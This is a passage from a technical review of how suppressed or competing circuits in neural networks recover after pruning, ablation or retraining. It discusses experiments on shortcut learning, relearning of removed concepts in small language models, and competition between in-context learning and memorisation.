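The researchers tested this more directly with small networks that started from random weights. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half, which served as the shortcut, and a harder picture in its bottom half, which determined the label. For comparison, they trained a network on the top digits alone, then gave it a new output layer trained on the full images. It reached 92.5% accuracy when the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. The network had learned nothing about the bottom half before it got the new output layer, so general visual features can evidently account for much of this accuracy.

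When the shortcut held for 95% or 99% of the training images, the networks trained on both halves beat this comparison in all three tasks, so they had learned something about the bottom half that the shortcut masked. When the shortcut held for every image, only the network for 7s and 9s clearly did better, with 99% against about 92%. For clothes and vehicles, recovery was no better than in a network that had never learned the feature, so it is not evidence that a suppressed version existed.

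In another comparison, the researchers reset and retrained increasing numbers of layers on the small balanced sets.

| Layers reset and retrained | Worst group, birds | Worst group, hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The bottom row estimates how much a network with no existing features can learn from the balanced data. For birds, it learns far too little to explain the recovery. For hair colour, it reaches most of the recovered performance, so only the last ten points or so clearly depend on what the original network had kept.

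### Relearning after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, come closer to testing what grows after a deletion. They fine-tuned three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how much their activation differed between place names and other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model.

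The table shows how well the models recognised names of all kinds. F1 combines the share of real names that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and neurons removed | Before | After pruning | Two epochs of retraining | Eight epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
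| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability at the task, then took two epochs to regain about 98% of what it had lost. The original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs, so the speed of recovery is weak evidence that the model was strengthening something it already had for this task.

The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Removing the supposed place-name neurons did much less damage than removing the same number at random, so they were not the neurons that mattered most for performance. After eight more epochs of training, the pruned model did better than the original. The original had probably not finished learning, and an intact model might have improved just as much with the same extra training.

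To find out where the concept had gone, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again after retraining. In the original DistilBERT, the last layer had the largest share of highly ranked neurons, at 22%. After pruning and retraining, its share fell to 9%, and layer 4 had the largest, at 20%. In DistilGPT2, the largest share moved from the last layer to the one before it, whereas after random pruning the last layer's share rose. In GPT-2, the highly ranked neurons became more evenly spread across layers. The ranking only compares neurons with each other, so a higher rank does not prove that a neuron represents place names more strongly than before.

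The researchers also asked whether neurons that regained the concept had previously responded to something similar. For each neuron, they compared the average meaning of the five words that activated it most before pruning with that of the top five after retraining. In DistilBERT, neurons that responded strongly to place names after retraining tended to have had similar top words before pruning. One neuron's original top words included "Egyptian" and "Bronze". After two epochs of retraining, they included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight epochs "Bronze" had returned alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

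Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed" for relearning, but they warn against drawing a definite link. High similarity could simply mean that a neuron had changed little. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had similar top words before and after, whether or not they had become important for place names. Even a clear link would not show that the network already contained a suppressed place-name circuit, because a neuron that responded to nationalities could have learned a new but related function.

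### Telling regrowth from new learning

Recovery after retraining does not show which components recovered the behaviour or what they did before. Testing the network immediately after the removal, before any weights change, measures self-repair separately. Distinguishing the growth of an existing circuit from new learning also requires a control network that is as similar as possible but lacks the suppressed circuit. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained only on the top digits was such a control.

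An experimenter could make two copies of a language model and remove the dominant circuit from both. They would also remove the suspected suppressed circuit from one copy and an equally large set of unrelated components from the other, since any extra damage might slow recovery. Both copies would then train on the same data for the same number of steps, with the removed parts held at zero. If the copy that kept the suppressed circuit recovered faster, that circuit contributed to the recovery. Ablating it after retraining would show whether the recovered behaviour relied on it.

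Lo and colleagues showed that a damaged model can relearn a task, but not how much of the recovery comes from suppressed circuits growing. They used random pruning, which can show whether recovery depends on which neurons are removed but not whether the surviving neurons already had the relevant function.

Training an intact network for the same extra time is also useful, as the DistilGPT2 scores suggest, because ordinary progress in training can otherwise look like compensation for the removed circuit.

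### Changing the speed of competing circuits

Researchers can also intervene while circuits are still forming. This makes it easier to see whether one circuit's progress limits another's.

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) developed a theory of this competition. The network read a list of 100 items, each with one of two labels, and then had to label an item repeated from the list. All the items came from a fixed set, so the network could either copy the label from the list or memorise the labels for the whole set. Copying is an example of in-context learning, in which a network uses information in its input without changing its weights.

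In a simplified version of the network, an attention head copies and an MLP memorises, and their logits add. Early in training, the speed at which the head learns is proportional to

c₁ = average of σ(−φ)

Here φ is the logit with which the MLP alone favours the right label, and σ converts a logit into a probability. So c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone would give to the wrong label. Before the MLP has memorised anything, c₁ is about ½. Once the MLP gives the right label 99% probability on every item, c₁ is 0.01. The head can still change, but it learns fifty times more slowly because the MLP leaves little error for it to learn from.

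Once the head has learned to copy, it slows memorisation in turn, because it multiplies the signal for memorising by e^(−w), where w is the head's contribution to the logit. If w is 5, memorisation runs at less than a hundredth of its former speed.

The theory implies that the faster circuit dominates, even when the network has room for both. In the experiments, networks memorised sets of well under about 10,000 items and learned to copy when the set was much larger. Near the threshold, most training runs ended with one strategy or the other. The theory also predicted that the threshold would rise with the length of the list to a power of about 1.43, and the measured exponent in the unsimplified network was 1.41.

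According to Nguyen and Reddy's equations, deleting a memorised solution and continuing training would return c₁ to ½ and let the copying head learn at full speed, though they did not run this experiment. But unless something kept the MLP from relearning, it might memorise the set again first and suppress the copying head again.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) changed the speed of each circuit directly in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The network could predict the next state either by counting what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which also works for new chains, or by recognising which training chain had produced the sequence and recalling that chain's probabilities.

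With fewer than about 94 chains, the network turned to memorising. With more, it formed the counting circuit, and again there were few intermediate cases near the threshold. The researchers then made two changes:

- They weakened the gradient on one part of the counting circuit, the first layer's attention to the previous state. The architecture and the data stayed the same, but the threshold roughly doubled.
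- They told a later layer which chain each sequence came from, which sped up memorisation. The threshold rose about tenfold.

In both cases, the network memorised at numbers of chains where it would otherwise have learned to count. The gradient experiment is cleaner, because telling the network which chain it is reading also makes the memorising circuit's task easier. Both results come from only four random seeds, but they show that the outcome depends on how fast the two circuits develop relative to each other.

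Gibson and colleagues also explain how a small early lead can become decisive. If the network's output is a weighted mixture of two circuits' predictions, training gives more weight to the circuit that currently predicts better. The other circuit's gradient shrinks along with its weight, so it falls further behind even if it would eventually have predicted better.

A suppressed circuit can also grow without any removal if the dominant one leaves some error. With more than 94 chains but fewer than an estimated 7,000, the network first learned to count and then, after much more training, memorised the chains. Counting gives imprecise estimates when a sequence is short, so the memorising circuit could still reduce the error by recognising the chain.

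### Heads that can all do the job

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, blocked competitors starting at the first step of training. Their two-layer network saw two images with randomly assigned labels, then had to give the matching label for another image from one of the two classes. It reached 99.99% accuracy, and all eight heads in its second layer became induction heads to some extent.

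With the weights frozen, the network stayed at about 98% accuracy without its strongest head, and that head alone also reached about 98%. Other heads also did fairly well alone, and those that attended more strongly to the right label tended to do better. The researchers then retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head working, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Every head learned the task almost perfectly.

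Heads that remained weaker in the full network could therefore do the whole task on their own. This is consistent with the heads sharing an error, because the weaker heads would stop learning once the combined output was right. But the experiment blocked the other heads before any of them had formed, so although it shows that each head could learn the task, it doesn't show that a suppressed head would regrow after a later deletion.

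Removing all but one second-layer head also delayed learning, whichever head remained. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest when each head trained alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that the strongest head's presence may have helped Head 1 form sooner.

### When a rival helps a circuit form

The clearest evidence for such help comes from *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), which studies two strategies that give different answers on some inputs. The paper uses a similar task with 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, but keeps each character's label the same throughout training. The network could find the matching character in its input and copy the label beside it, as before. Or it could learn each character's label during training, then find that label anywhere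 in the input and copy it.

The network learned the matching strategy early in training, then later switched to recall and lost the ability to match. The two strategies used almost the same second layer, which copies whichever label it attends to, but they competed for the first layer. Most of the change took place there, as the heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position.

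To test whether matching depends on recall to form, the researchers trained networks on data in which labels changed from one sequence to the next, which made recall useless. The networks made little progress for a long time, although matching should have formed more easily if the two circuits only competed. When the researchers supplied the second layer and output weights from a network that had ended training using recall, and froze those weights, matching formed quickly.

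Being able to learn recall therefore seems to help the network build a second layer that matching can also use. Preventing recall from the start removes a competitor to matching, but it also removes a source of training for the shared layer. The researchers prevented recall by changing the data rather than by ablating a circuit, but the fixed-weight experiment supports the idea that the second layer is the bottleneck.

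Singh and colleagues describe the same idea in a small mathematical model. Written with single numbers in place of vectors, its loss is

L = [(a\*b\*c\* − abc)² + μ] × (d\*b\*c\* − dbc)² + α(ad)²

The starred values are the targets. Matching and recall both need b and c, so deleting either variable would disable both strategies. Matching also needs a, and recall also needs d. The last term penalises having both a and d, and μ makes recall the better strategy in the long run. Setting d to zero late in training would remove the penalty on a while leaving b and c in place, so matching could grow. If d were set to zero at the start, training could develop b and c only through matching.

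The timing also mattered in the real network. In another run, the researchers trained a network only on data that recall could solve and matching could not. They saved its second layer at different points and tested whether each version allowed matching to form on data where recall was useless. Versions saved between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences did, but earlier and later ones did not. The shared part was presumably too undeveloped early on, and had probably become too specialised later. A lack of error cannot explain the later failures, because recall was useless on the new data.

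The researchers also took whole networks from the recall-only run and continued training them on the original data, which either strategy could solve. Networks taken from early in the run learned matching for a while, but those taken later never did. Here, recall was already solving the task, so little error remained to train matching, and the specialised second layer may also have hindered it.

These experiments include a comparison close to the control for regrowth. Two networks ended up relying on recall, one that had once used matching and one that had only ever learned recall. In the network that had once used matching, the second layer from the end of training still allowed matching to form quickly, but the other network's did not. A circuit that has lost its influence may therefore leave behind a part that makes relearning easier. However, the two networks had trained on different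 data, which could explain the difference instead.
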